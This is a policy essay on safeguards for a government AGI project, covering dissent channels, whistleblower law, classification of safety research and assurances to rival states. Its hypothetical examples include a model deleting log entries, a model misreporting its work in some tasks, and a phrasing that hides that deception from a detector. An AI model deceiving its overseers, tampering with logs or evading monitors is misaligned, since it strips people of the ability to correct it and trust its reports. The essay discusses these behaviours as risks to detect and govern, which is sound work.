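The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a procedure for "differing professional opinions" in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it may be the most instructive model for an AGI project, because it aims to settle a technical dispute as well as report it. The steps below come from a directive by the NRC (2023):

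1. Discussion. The objector normally has to raise the issue informally with managers first.
2. Written submission. The objector fills in a form that describes the agency's position, explains what is wrong with it and sets out what could happen if the agency keeps it. The form also asks for names of possible reviewers.
3. Screening. A program manager aims to accept or reject the submission within ten business days. Only settled positions qualify, and staff who disagree with a draft use a separate "non-concurrence" process.
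4. Panel. Normally three people review the issue, including one from the objector's list. They agree on a summary of the dispute with the objector and aim to report within 75 business days.
5. Decision. A senior manager, usually the head of the office that took the disputed position, decides and explains why. The panel's report does not bind the manager.
6. Appeal. An employee can appeal to the NRC's top staff official, or in some cases to the commissioners. Contractors cannot appeal.

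An objector who wants to stay anonymous can give an unsigned submission to a manager who agrees to file it and relay questions and answers. This protects the objector less well in a small team. If the objection concerned deleted log entries that only five people had seen, for example, colleagues could guess who had complained.

The procedure would also be too slow for AI. The NRC aims to decide a case within 135 business days and an appeal within 77, or about 42 weeks. In the earlier example, where a model comes up for review every eight weeks, five more models would reach the board before the engineer got a final decision. The disputed work can continue in the meantime, and objectors must carry out their assigned tasks even if they lose.

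An AGI project would need deadlines measured in days, and a faster route for emergencies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent intelligence warnings to the president and other top officials since 1959. In its first year it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. For less urgent disputes, the project could attach every open objection to the safety case that goes to the board. The NRC similarly requires managers to enclose the case file when they send the commissioners a document that someone has formally disputed.

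Critics doubt that the panels are independent enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, points out in *NRC’s Decision Making* that an objector can nominate only one of at least three members, so sympathizers will not have a majority. But panels do sometimes agree with objectors. In a case described in the group's *Obstruction of Injustice*, a panel upheld an employee's complaint that NRC inspectors had wrongly cited the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska for five violations. Researchers who thought an AGI project's safety rules were too strict could use the same procedure, so the rules should stay in force until the panel has finished.

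### The State Department's dissent channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, when officials were worried about leaks. An employee can send a message to the secretary of state's policy planning staff, who usually reply within 60 days. There is no review panel or appeal, and the reply may simply restate existing policy.

*Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach 2020), a study for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes a memo in which the diplomat Joseph Cassidy challenged American political strategy in Iraq. Long afterwards, planning staff told him that the memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". An AGI project in a race could easily respond to its engineers' warnings in the same way.

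The design makes some sense for foreign policy, since no panel of experts could determine the right strategy in Iraq. But a panel could order more tests to find out why a model was deleting log entries, so an AGI project has less excuse for leaving an objection unresolved.

The Dissent Channel also shows how leaders can keep objections from Congress. In 1975 a House committee subpoenaed a memo by Thomas Boyatt, a diplomat who had criticized American policy before and during the Cyprus crisis. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded the committee to accept a blend of several memos instead. Boyatt said the State Department had cut up his text and mixed it with other material to disguise it.

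### How often staff object and what happens to them

Few people use either channel. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found that State Department staff had sent an average of five to ten dissent messages a year since 1971, apart from a surge in the late 1970s. NRC staff filed slightly more than three differing professional opinions a year between 2010 and 2018, and almost 15 objections a year through the process for objecting to drafts. Most differing professional opinions between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days to resolve, although the NRC's target at the time was 120.

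Low numbers of formal objections could mean that staff resolve most disagreements informally, but surveys suggest that fear is partly responsible. In one survey, only 15 percent of NRC staff were willing to raise a safety concern through the formal opinion program, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*. In 2013, 75 percent of respondents who had objected to drafts said they had received worse performance ratings as a result.

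Van Schooten and Schwellenbach also report a 2016 survey in which every respondent who had filed a formal opinion described negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings. However, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* warns that the 100 percent could represent a single person. The article also gives a firmer figure from the NRC's 2015 general staff survey, in which 68 percent said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation.

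These surveys measure what staff believe, and retaliation is hard to prove, but the fear is long-standing. The NRC Office of the Inspector General noted in an audit that reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 had all found staff afraid of reprisals, so repeated attempts to improve the program had not solved the problem.

Investigators have occasionally confirmed retaliation. The State Department's inspector general found that Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, had punished two subordinates who used the Dissent Channel in 1994 to oppose a visa for the president of Sinn Féin. The secretary of state reprimanded her, but she kept her job. Some objections have succeeded. In 2019, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission employee's objection about reactor fuel led the agency to clarify its policies after he appealed, and its top staff official commended him.

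In an AGI project, a manager could punish an engineer who raises a safety concern without changing her pay or title, by removing her access to the newest model or giving her computing time to someone else. The project's rules would need to treat this as retaliation and make the manager prove another reason for it.

### What the law offers people with clearances

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 bars federal agencies from punishing employees for disclosing lawbreaking, gross waste or serious danger. It does not cover the CIA, the NSA and several other intelligence agencies, and the FBI has separate rules. The president can also exclude any unit whose main work is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but must do so before the agency acts against the employee. Protection for the project's staff would therefore depend heavily on where the government put the project and whether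 it employed them directly.

| Her employer | Main protection against retaliation | Who reviews her complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Whistleblower Protection Act | Office of Special Counsel, a federal personnel board, then the courts |
| Contractor for the Energy Department | 2013 defense act | Inspector general, then the courts |
| NSA | 2012 presidential directive and later statutes | Agency officials, then a panel of inspectors general |
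| Contractor for the NSA | 2018 statute | Much the same as for NSA staff |

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets staff and contractors of the intelligence agencies report an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. The act did not forbid retaliation.

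President Obama filled part of that gap in 2012 with a directive that barred retaliation against intelligence employees, including through their security clearances. Congress put similar rules into law in 2014 and extended them to intelligence contractors in 2018. But complaints of retaliation stay inside the executive branch. After the agency's own review, the engineer could ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy.

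Even the stronger protections have a weakness, because nobody can work on a classified project without a clearance. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance, citing his criminal record. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the federal personnel board could not review the merits of that denial. Egan was not a whistleblower, but courts have applied the ruling to people who said they were. If the project's leaders declared the engineer unreliable, a court would probably not examine whether they believed it.

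### The 2019 Ukraine complaint

A report can also get stuck on its way to Congress. On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer complained to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies. The complaint alleged that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent, and on 26 August he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence.

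Maguire had seven days to forward the complaint but consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead. On 3 September, the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that the complaint was not an "urgent concern", because the president's phone call was not an intelligence activity. On 9 September, Atkinson told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. After press reports and a House subpoena, the administration gave it to the committees on 25 September, 23 days late. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. In 2025, Trump revoked the security clearance of Mark Zaid, one of the officer's lawyers, but a federal judge blocked this in December.

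Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, so an agency's head can no longer withhold a complaint by disputing that, as Maguire did. But the inspector general's report still goes to the committees through the agency's head. A charter for a state AGI project could have the inspector general send the report directly to Congress, with a copy to the project's director. It should also define broadly what staff can report, since training a model may not be an "intelligence activity" either.

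### Telling the public

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give national defense information to people who are not entitled to it, punishable by up to ten years in prison per count. Prosecutors generally need to show only that the leaker acted willfully and had reason to believe the information could harm the United States or help a foreign nation. They don't have to show that the leaker wanted to hurt the country.

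The Espionage Act has no exception for disclosures that benefit the public, and judges have usually kept juries from considering a leaker's motives. At Daniel Ellsberg's trial in 1973, his lawyer asked why he had copied the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the judge did not let him answer. The judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct. Daniel Hale, who leaked documents about drone strikes, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 45 months in prison in 2021.

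Canada's secrecy law includes a narrow public-interest defense. A court can acquit an official who revealed a crime by the government if the public interest in the disclosure outweighed the harm. The official must normally have reported the crime first to senior officials and then to an independent review body, unless speaking out was necessary to prevent death or serious injury. An American version for AGI could protect an engineer whose reports had gone unanswered, but not the disclosure of model weights or technical methods, which the public would not need to see.

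The argument for such a defense is that staff who use official channels may end up reporting to the people causing the danger. AI researchers outside government can resign and speak publicly. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants stronger AI regulation, thinks that the Hugging Face attacks and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, did more than anything else to build support in Congress for acting on AI. Someone who resigned from a classified project could give a general warning but would still have to keep the evidence secret.

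### When an uncertain danger counts

Legal protection often depends on what the whistleblower reports. The Whistleblower Protection Act and the 2013 contractor law both cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. In a 2008 case about a park police chief who had warned of understaffing, a federal appeals court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

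Suppose the engineer thinks, based on the deleted log entries, that the next model has a 5 percent chance of escaping control within two years. A colleague with the same data estimates one in a thousand. The harm would be extremely serious, but she cannot describe how it would happen and her colleague's estimate is 50 times lower, so a judge could reasonably call her fear speculative. Her managers could also say that she merely disagrees about how much risk to accept, and the law gives less protection to policy disagreements. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach add that, according to the Office of Special Counsel, it is "untested" whether the law protects people who use a dissent channel.

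Hastings-Woodhouse would broaden the rule to cover a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. Under existing law, the whistleblower must reasonably believe that the information shows a substantial and specific danger. With the change, the engineer would need to believe only that reporting the deletions could help. Even her skeptical colleague might believe that, since a report could lead to a cheap test that found the cause.

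This standard would be far too loose for public disclosures. Someone might sincerely believe that publishing all the project's methods would prevent a catastrophe by ending its lead. The standard is much easier to defend for reports to the safety board, inspectors general and congressional committees, where a mistaken warning takes up some staff time.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, with members of both parties, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who act in good faith, and they would not have to prove that anyone broke the law (Luskin, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*). They could complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not act, sue in federal court. Remedies would include reinstatement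 and double back pay, and employers could not use contracts to make workers give up these rights (Congress.wiki, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

The bill was still in the Senate's health and labor committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may be better in the new Congress, where Wiblin sees signs, which he admits are unclear, that protection for AI staff could win enough votes to override a veto.

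The bill would probably do little for staff on a classified project. Its stated purpose is to prohibit employment discrimination, and a ban on firing people does not give them permission to reveal secrets. A whistleblower who lost a clearance would still face the *Egan* ruling. The bill's definition of an AI violation includes failing to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", so it would bring the same uncertainty into AI law. Congress would need to write separate protections for a state project, including a cleared body that can hear complaints and restore clearances.

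### Leaks and sabotage

A security officer could object that these channels would help disloyal staff. A spy might file complaints to learn what other teams were doing, or to tie up the project's best engineers in reviews. Written objections can also leak, as happened at the State Department with a 2016 memo on Syria and a 2017 memo against Trump's travel ban, which about 1,000 employees signed.

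Channels for objections and reports could leak secrets or help saboteurs, but these risks are manageable. An engineer who files a report would already know what it contains, and the people who read it would have clearances. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission restricts the records of an open case to people who need to see them, and it can reject a complaint that repeats an old one without significant new information. If work continued during the review, a saboteur would gain little from filing an objection and would attract attention. The power to halt a training run is riskier, so it needs the quick checks by senior staff that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

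Closing the channels would also create a security risk. The State Department opened its Dissent Channel partly because frustrated officials were leaking. An engineer who believes the project could kill millions of people and has no one inside it to tell has a strong reason to go to a reporter. A prompt and serious answer from an internal channel would remove much of that reason.

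## Publishing safety research from a classified program

An engineer's warning reaches only people with clearances, even when the project handles it well. Some advocates of conditions also want the project to publish its safety research so that outside scientists and companies can use it. Hastings-Woodhouse does not include this among her seven features. The closest she comes is proposing a verification team outside the project's secret core, with lighter clearances, so that it could work with other countries.

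Publication would let outsiders look for mistakes. If the project's main test for deception had a flaw, its own staff might miss it, because they would all have learned the same method. Companies and foreign laboratories could also use the research on their own models. Advocates consider even rivals' use of it a benefit, because a Chinese system that escaped its developers' control would also endanger Americans.

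A classified program has serious reasons not to publish its safety research. A paper on how a model evaded its monitors would reveal how capable the model was and help hackers find the weak monitors. A method that makes models more reliable may also make them more useful, and so help a rival catch up. Withholding research has worked before. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recall that American physicists held back a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, rejected it and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

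Withholding safety research would have a different effect. Germany's mistake about graphite left it without a reactor, but a rival that made a mistake about AI deception would still have its powerful model and would trust it too much.

### What the leading laboratories publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish a fair amount of alignment research, and critics of a state project would compare it with these companies. The companies release long documents with their major models, which can include unflattering information. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that Apollo Research would not formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and both published the results.

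AI companies are much less open about how they build their models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that algorithmic insights increasingly go unpublished for commercial reasons, and suggests that governments may also need to restrict the riskiest ones. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

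Most of this openness is voluntary. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model, but it does not cover alignment research in general. A state could also hardly enforce it against a federal project. If the government took over these companies without a publication rule, the public would probably be learning less about AI safety within months.

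### Secret by decision and secret from creation

Information is ordinarily classified only if an official decides to classify it. Under rules that President Obama issued in 2009, the official may do so if the government produces or controls the information and its release could damage national security. The official must set a date for the secrecy to end, normally within 10 years but sometimes 25. The rules forbid classifying information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. They also exempt basic research with no clear connection to national security, but an AGI project's leaders could easily claim that everything the project learned had such a connection.

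Nuclear "restricted data" is secret from the moment someone creates it, and its secrecy does not expire automatically. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of their fuel, and the use of that fuel to make energy. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the rule applies even to a student who works out a weapon design alone.

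Alignment research does not fit the definition of restricted data, although some of what a model writes might. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating restricted data, even if it combined only public sources. A safety paper that quoted such answers would have the same problem.

Congress could create a similar category for AI. Mark and Scher find that no agency now has the authority to classify private AI research. Even with a new law, the government would have to convince a court that a paper would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage before it could stop the author from publishing. Mark and Scher doubted in 2025 that the government could do this for dangers nobody had yet demonstrated. The Hugging Face attack gives the government more evidence, but it would still have to connect the danger to a particular paper.

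These obstacles protect outsiders but would do little for the project's own staff, who would sign secrecy agreements. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the review he had agreed to, although the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. Under existing law, a state project could therefore keep all its research secret unless its charter required publication.

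### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the government briefly stopped a private publication. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out from interviews and public sources how a hydrogen bomb operates, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to print his article. The government invoked the Atomic Energy Act to stop it. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". On 26 March he issued an injunction against publishing the article's technical passages.

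The secret came out despite the injunction. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and listed the published sources that revealed it. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he answered in a secret opinion that the defendants could not read. Another newspaper then printed a second letter that revealed the secret. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

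No higher court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional, so the case is a weak legal precedent. It is better evidence that a ban fails once enough outsiders can reconstruct the secret. The government also argued that harmless public facts can become dangerous when someone combines them. This concern is stronger now because an AI model can combine thousands of papers. Reviewers of a state project's publications should therefore assess them together as well as individually.

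### What other secret programs released

The Smyth Report, an official account of how the United States built the atomic bomb, came out on 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* gives the rules for what the report could include. An item had to help readers understand the project or help scientists in their work. Competent scientists had to know it already or be able to deduce it. It also had to be either irrelevant to making bombs or something that 15 people could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. The report left out how to construct the bomb.

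The Smyth Report gave Americans a basis for debating atomic energy, and Soviet scientists studied it closely. A later edition dropped a sentence about a by-product that can shut down a reactor, and Soviet readers reportedly compared the editions and noticed the omission.

After the war the program released research quickly. Quist writes that about 120 scientists reviewed some 1,200 documents in 1947 and recommended more than 1,000 for release. From 1948 laboratory directors could release reports in approved fields on their own authority, and more than half of the technical papers the laboratories published in 1949 were released this way. But officials also withheld information about experiments that had exposed people to radiation, citing possible lawsuits and "administrative embarrassment".

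Laser fusion research took much longer to declassify. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory wanted to use lasers to make tiny pellets of fuel fuse, which involves some of the same physics as a hydrogen bomb. When Keith Brueckner, a physicist working with a private company, had the same idea, officials threatened him with jail, according to Scienceline (2015). The government let Livermore's John Nuckolls speak publicly about the idea in May 1972, and he published a paper in *Nature* that September. Much of the work stayed secret for another two decades. Lindl, McCrory and Campbell (1992), who worked in the field, wrote that a review had found the restrictions excessive. *Veil of Secrecy Is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (Physics Today, 1994) reported that the Energy Department decided in December 1993 to release more, noting that researchers abroad were already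 publishing such work.

Coded locks on nuclear weapons are the closest parallel to alignment research, because they are a safety technology that a country might want its enemy to have. In December 1962, six months after Kennedy's order, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech. Officials hoped the Soviet Union would copy the idea. Soviet forces later had their own controls, but it is hard to tell whether the speech influenced them.

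The United States shared the idea of locks on nuclear weapons but kept the engineering secret. Secrecy News' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* quotes a 2010 statement by an Energy Department official that lists "use control information" among the classified design details. After 2001, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but reportedly did not share its locks. Pakistani officials might not have wanted them, since they feared that American devices could contain a hidden off switch. A rival would have the same worry about alignment software from a US government laboratory, but could check a published method for itself.

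Cryptographers have tried voluntary review. In the late 1970s the NSA feared that academic research on codes would help foreign governments hide their messages. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a U.S. House of Representatives report, covers the dispute in a long chapter. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that authors send their papers to the agency before publication but remain free to ignore its advice. Many authors cooperated, and the NSA asked for few changes. In 1989 it persuaded Xerox to hold back a paper by Ralph Merkle, but an outsider posted it online. Open research later produced much of the encryption that protects online payments today.

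*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes a stricter form of prepublication review for AI. High-risk organizations would have to submit their results to an authority before publishing them, and automated classifiers might speed up the review. The review is meant to catch research that an agreement has banned, so most safety papers should pass, but after a delay.

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985, made it federal policy that the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that agencies should classify research when national security requires control. Later administrations have reaffirmed the directive, which has helped universities resist vague restrictions on unclassified research. It would not keep a state AGI project's research open, because the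 project could classify it.

### A rule for releasing results

In most of these cases the government chose what to release and when. A condition would have to make release the normal outcome for some kinds of research, while keeping dangerous details secret. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a useful starting point, a four-level ladder of disclosure that separates the evidence for a safety claim from details of what a system can do. A simpler rule for a state project could work like this:

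1. Sort. The authors divide each paper into general methods, findings about one model, and details that expose the system. A specialist on the safety board's staff must agree with the division.
2. Set a date. General methods come out 90 days after the authors submit the paper, unless someone objects. Google's security researchers give software makers the same 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.
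3. Make the objector prove it. An objector has to identify the passage and explain what a rival could do with it that the rival could not do already.
4. Appeal outside the project. A panel with clearances, whose members do not work for the project, decides within 20 days. If it does not decide, the paper comes out.

Someone must agree to how the research is sorted, because publication can't be undone. After that, research should be released if no one objects, since officials in a secret program rarely get into trouble for keeping too much secret.

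The wording of the test for release also matters. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed the release of information only if it would not "adversely" affect national security, and Quist reports that one of the Atomic Energy Commission's directors of classification found it hard to conclude that about anything. The 1954 Act changed the test to "undue risk" so that more could be released.

Congress has used a similar rule. In 1992 it ordered agencies to release their records on President Kennedy's assassination unless they had "clear and convincing evidence" that release would do certain kinds of harm. An independent board ruled on disputes, and only the president could overrule it. The board opened a great many records before it closed in 1998. Congress set a final deadline of October 2017, but Presidents Trump and Biden both postponed part of the release, and large batches came out only in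 2025. A president could delay safety research in the same way, so the charter should require a written explanation to Congress for each delay.

### A test for deception goes through the rule

Suppose the project's alignment team builds a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The team trains 40 copies of an old public model to hide a fact and leaves another 40 copies honest. The detector catches 34 of the 40 deceptive copies and wrongly flags 2 of the honest ones. The team runs it on the project's newest model during 1,000 routine tasks. The detector flags 11 tasks, and the team confirms that the model misreported its work in 7 of them. The team also finds that one way of wording instructions hides the deception from the detector.

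| Part of the paper | Kind of result | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| How to build the detector, and its results on the 80 old copies | General method | Comes out after 90 days |
| The 7 deceptive tasks in 1,000 | Finding about one model | Goes to the board and the congressional committee at once, and to the public when the project retires the model or after a year, whichever is sooner |
| The wording that defeats the detector, and which internal signals it reads in the newest model | Detail that exposes the system | Stays secret, with a yearly review |

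On day 85 a security officer objects to releasing the detector, because a rival could train its models to get past it. The objection has some force, but a rival that did this would mostly be misleading itself about its own models. The officer cannot name any ability the rival would gain, so the panel rejects the objection on day 100. It agrees to withhold the exact questions the team used, because AI models learn from public text and a future model might recognize them.

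The detector is released that day. Three months later, a university group tries it on other models and finds that it also flags models that are writing fiction. The project's team had never tested for this. The board learns the detector's alarms need checking, and it can ask for a better version before the next safety case relies on the detector.

Sorting methods from secrets is the weak point, because the project's leaders could press authors to build every new method on the newest model so that nobody could separate the two. The board should therefore ask teams to repeat important results on an older public model, as this team did, and give them the computing time to do so.

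### Results that help safety and capability

Some results would both improve safety and speed up AI development. For example, a new training method might make models more honest about their mistakes and also cut the computing power needed for training. For cases like this, the Atomic Energy Commission asked in 1950 whether a release would help the American program more than a potential enemy's. That test works less well for AI safety than for bombs, because Americans would also benefit if a rival's model became more honest. The panel should instead compare how much a release would speed up the least careful developers with how much it would reduce the danger from everyone's models.

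A rough calculation can settle the easier cases. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, a method that saves 10 percent is equivalent to about five weeks of progress. Keeping it secret would gain the project very little, so the project should publish it. A method that saves two-thirds is equivalent to a year of progress, and the panel would have good reason to hold it back. The project could still publish the evidence that the method makes models more honest, and explain how to implement it only in confidence to American companies with good security.

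These estimates would be easy to distort. The project's leaders would tend to exaggerate how much a result could help rivals, and researchers who wanted credit for their work might play it down. The panel would need its own technical staff to check both groups' claims. The project should also tell Congress each year how many safety results it had withheld and why, so that lawmakers could notice if it had started calling every safety result a capability secret.

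## Commitments to rival states

Published safety results might persuade a rival that an American AGI project will not lose control of its AI, but they would not show what Washington planned to do with a working AI. If Chinese leaders expected the project to leave them defenseless, they would have a strong reason to race, steal the model or attack the data centers, and any of these would push the project to break its own safety rules to move faster. Some advocates of safety conditions therefore want the United States to offer assurances, which are promises not to use an advantage against a rival state.

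### Why the promise is hard to believe

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger would promise to treat its neighbor well later to avoid a war now. But once it is stronger it will want to demand more, and no court can enforce the promise. The neighbor can foresee this and may attack while it still has a chance of winning.

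AGI could make promises between rival states unusually hard to trust. Power usually shifts slowly enough for the weaker state to find allies or build weapons, but a project that automated its own research might gain a decisive lead within months. No other state would then be strong enough to punish a broken promise. A president might also make a promise sincerely and then be replaced by someone who breaks it. In 2018, Donald Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran had kept to the deal's limits.

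The economist Thomas Schelling made a related point about threats in *Arms and Influence* (1966). If a guard threatens to shoot an intruder who takes another step, the threat works only if the intruder believes that standing still is safe. The United States could threaten China with tighter sanctions, or worse, for racing, but China would gain nothing by stopping if it expected the same treatment anyway.

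### How much trust a rival needs

Suppose a rival is deciding whether to hold back in return for an American promise. Let q be the probability, in the rival's judgment, that the United States will keep its word. Let K be the value to the rival of a kept promise, B the value of a broken one, and R the value of racing or sabotage, allowing for the chance that these go badly. The rival holds back if

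qK + (1 − q)B > R

As long as a kept promise is worth more than a broken one, this is the same as

q > (R − B) / (K − B)

The numbers below are invented, on a scale where higher is better for the rival.

| Situation | K | B | R | Trust needed (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 | 10 | 40 | more than 50% |
| The promise includes a larger share of the benefits | 85 | 10 | 40 | more than 40% |
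| The rival keeps its chips and staff ready, so it can restart | 70 | 25 | 40 | more than 33% |
| Better defenses make sabotage less likely to succeed | 70 | 10 | 25 | more than 25% |

If a kept promise were worth only 35, less than racing, no amount of trust would be enough.

The changes in the table reduce the trust a rival needs, while other measures raise q. A rival will trust a promise more if it could detect a breach early, if someone the president does not control could block the breach, or if breaking the promise would do the United States a lot of harm. For example, if inspections raised a rival's q from 30 to 55 percent, that would be enough to change its decision in the first row of the table.

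Nobody can measure these values, and a government's leaders may disagree about them. Washington would also need its own reasons to trust Beijing, because China could promise to hold back and then race in secret.

### What the project could offer

| Assurance | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared benefits, such as cheap access to models | Raises K | The project can cut off access during a dispute |
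| A stake in the project | Raises K, and q if the stake carries real votes | The host government can freeze or seize it |
| Limits on military use | Raise K | A breach may stay secret until someone uses the weapon |
| Advance notice of training runs | Raises q | Tells a saboteur when to strike |
| Inspection | Raises q | Inspectors may steal secrets or miss hidden machines |
| A promise to pause if the rival does | Raises K, because the rival loses no ground by stopping | A side that prepared in secret can restart first |

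A state could easily give its rivals advance notice of a training run. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Those notices are easy to trust because satellites would detect the launch anyway. But a training run can begin without any outside sign, so a rival that received no notice could not conclude that no run had begun.

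Nuclear testing provides a precedent for a mutual pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing and exploded a bomb within two days. It had clearly been preparing for some time, while the American program needed months to get back to full strength. An AGI project that joined a mutual pause would face similar pressure to restart in a rush if its rival restarted. Its charter should therefore keep the safety board's checkpoints in force even if a rival restarts.

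Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to plan from the start how it would use a decisive advantage without resorting to violence, provoking retaliation, or depriving adversaries of their sovereignty. She admits this may be impossible. In that case, she thinks the project should be willing to prioritize diplomacy over the advantage.

### A share in the project

The philosopher William MacAskill would go further and give other countries part of the project. His design, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), borrows from Intelsat, the organization the United States and its partners created in 1964 to run communications satellites. He describes the design as a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

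The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because of their role in making advanced chips. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or setting the goals that developers train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to a switch that could shut them down. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed.

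Other countries would be "in good standing" if they stopped training frontier models. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the project's equity. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

This design does much more to reassure American allies than China. The allies could shut down the data centers if a president tried to take over the project, but China would need one of them to do it on its behalf. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, and he would encourage China to join. But if every country were in good standing, China would receive about 0.9 percent of the equity for free, because the project would divide 5 percent equally among countries and another 5 percent by population. China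 could buy more by joining, though never enough to outvote the United States.

Fearon's problem also affects the timetable. The treaty would be interim, and the members would agree on permanent terms up to five years after AGI arrived, or in 2045 if that came sooner. A country that gave up its own frontier program at the start might have to negotiate the final terms when it had the least leverage. MacAskill wants a large lead because it would leave time to slow down at dangerous moments, but it would also make American promises harder for Beijing to believe.

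The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rely on property rights rather than a treaty organization. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies would build AGI under government regulation, and people and governments anywhere could buy shares. He suggests that a single country might own up to 20 percent. The host government would promise not to nationalize the company or force foreigners to sell, and the company would place many of its data centers abroad. If the host broke its promise, other governments could seize the data centers on their territory.

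Bostrom offers selling shares in an AGI company as an alternative to a state AGI project, but a state project could sell shares too. He argues that the rules protecting investors are older and more reliable than anything a government could invent for AGI. Wide ownership would also give many powerful people a reason to defend the arrangement. A foreign stake might bring little control, though. In his example, some shares would carry one vote and others 1,000, and the company could reserve the 1,000-vote shares for citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI.

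The main objection is that property rights between rivals tend to fail in a crisis. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank reserves. Chinese officials would remember this when considering buying a stake in an American AGI company. Bostrom himself accepts that a rival might build its own AGI even if it owned shares and trusted the host to respect them.

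### Sabotage as the alternative

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that if one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. A rival would first spy on the project, then covertly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the power plants that supply the data centers, or bomb the data centers themselves. Because each side could do this to the other, neither could expect to reach superintelligence alone. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction. It argues that the major powers are already in it and should make it more stable, for example by building data centers far from cities and agreeing on how an escalation would unfold.

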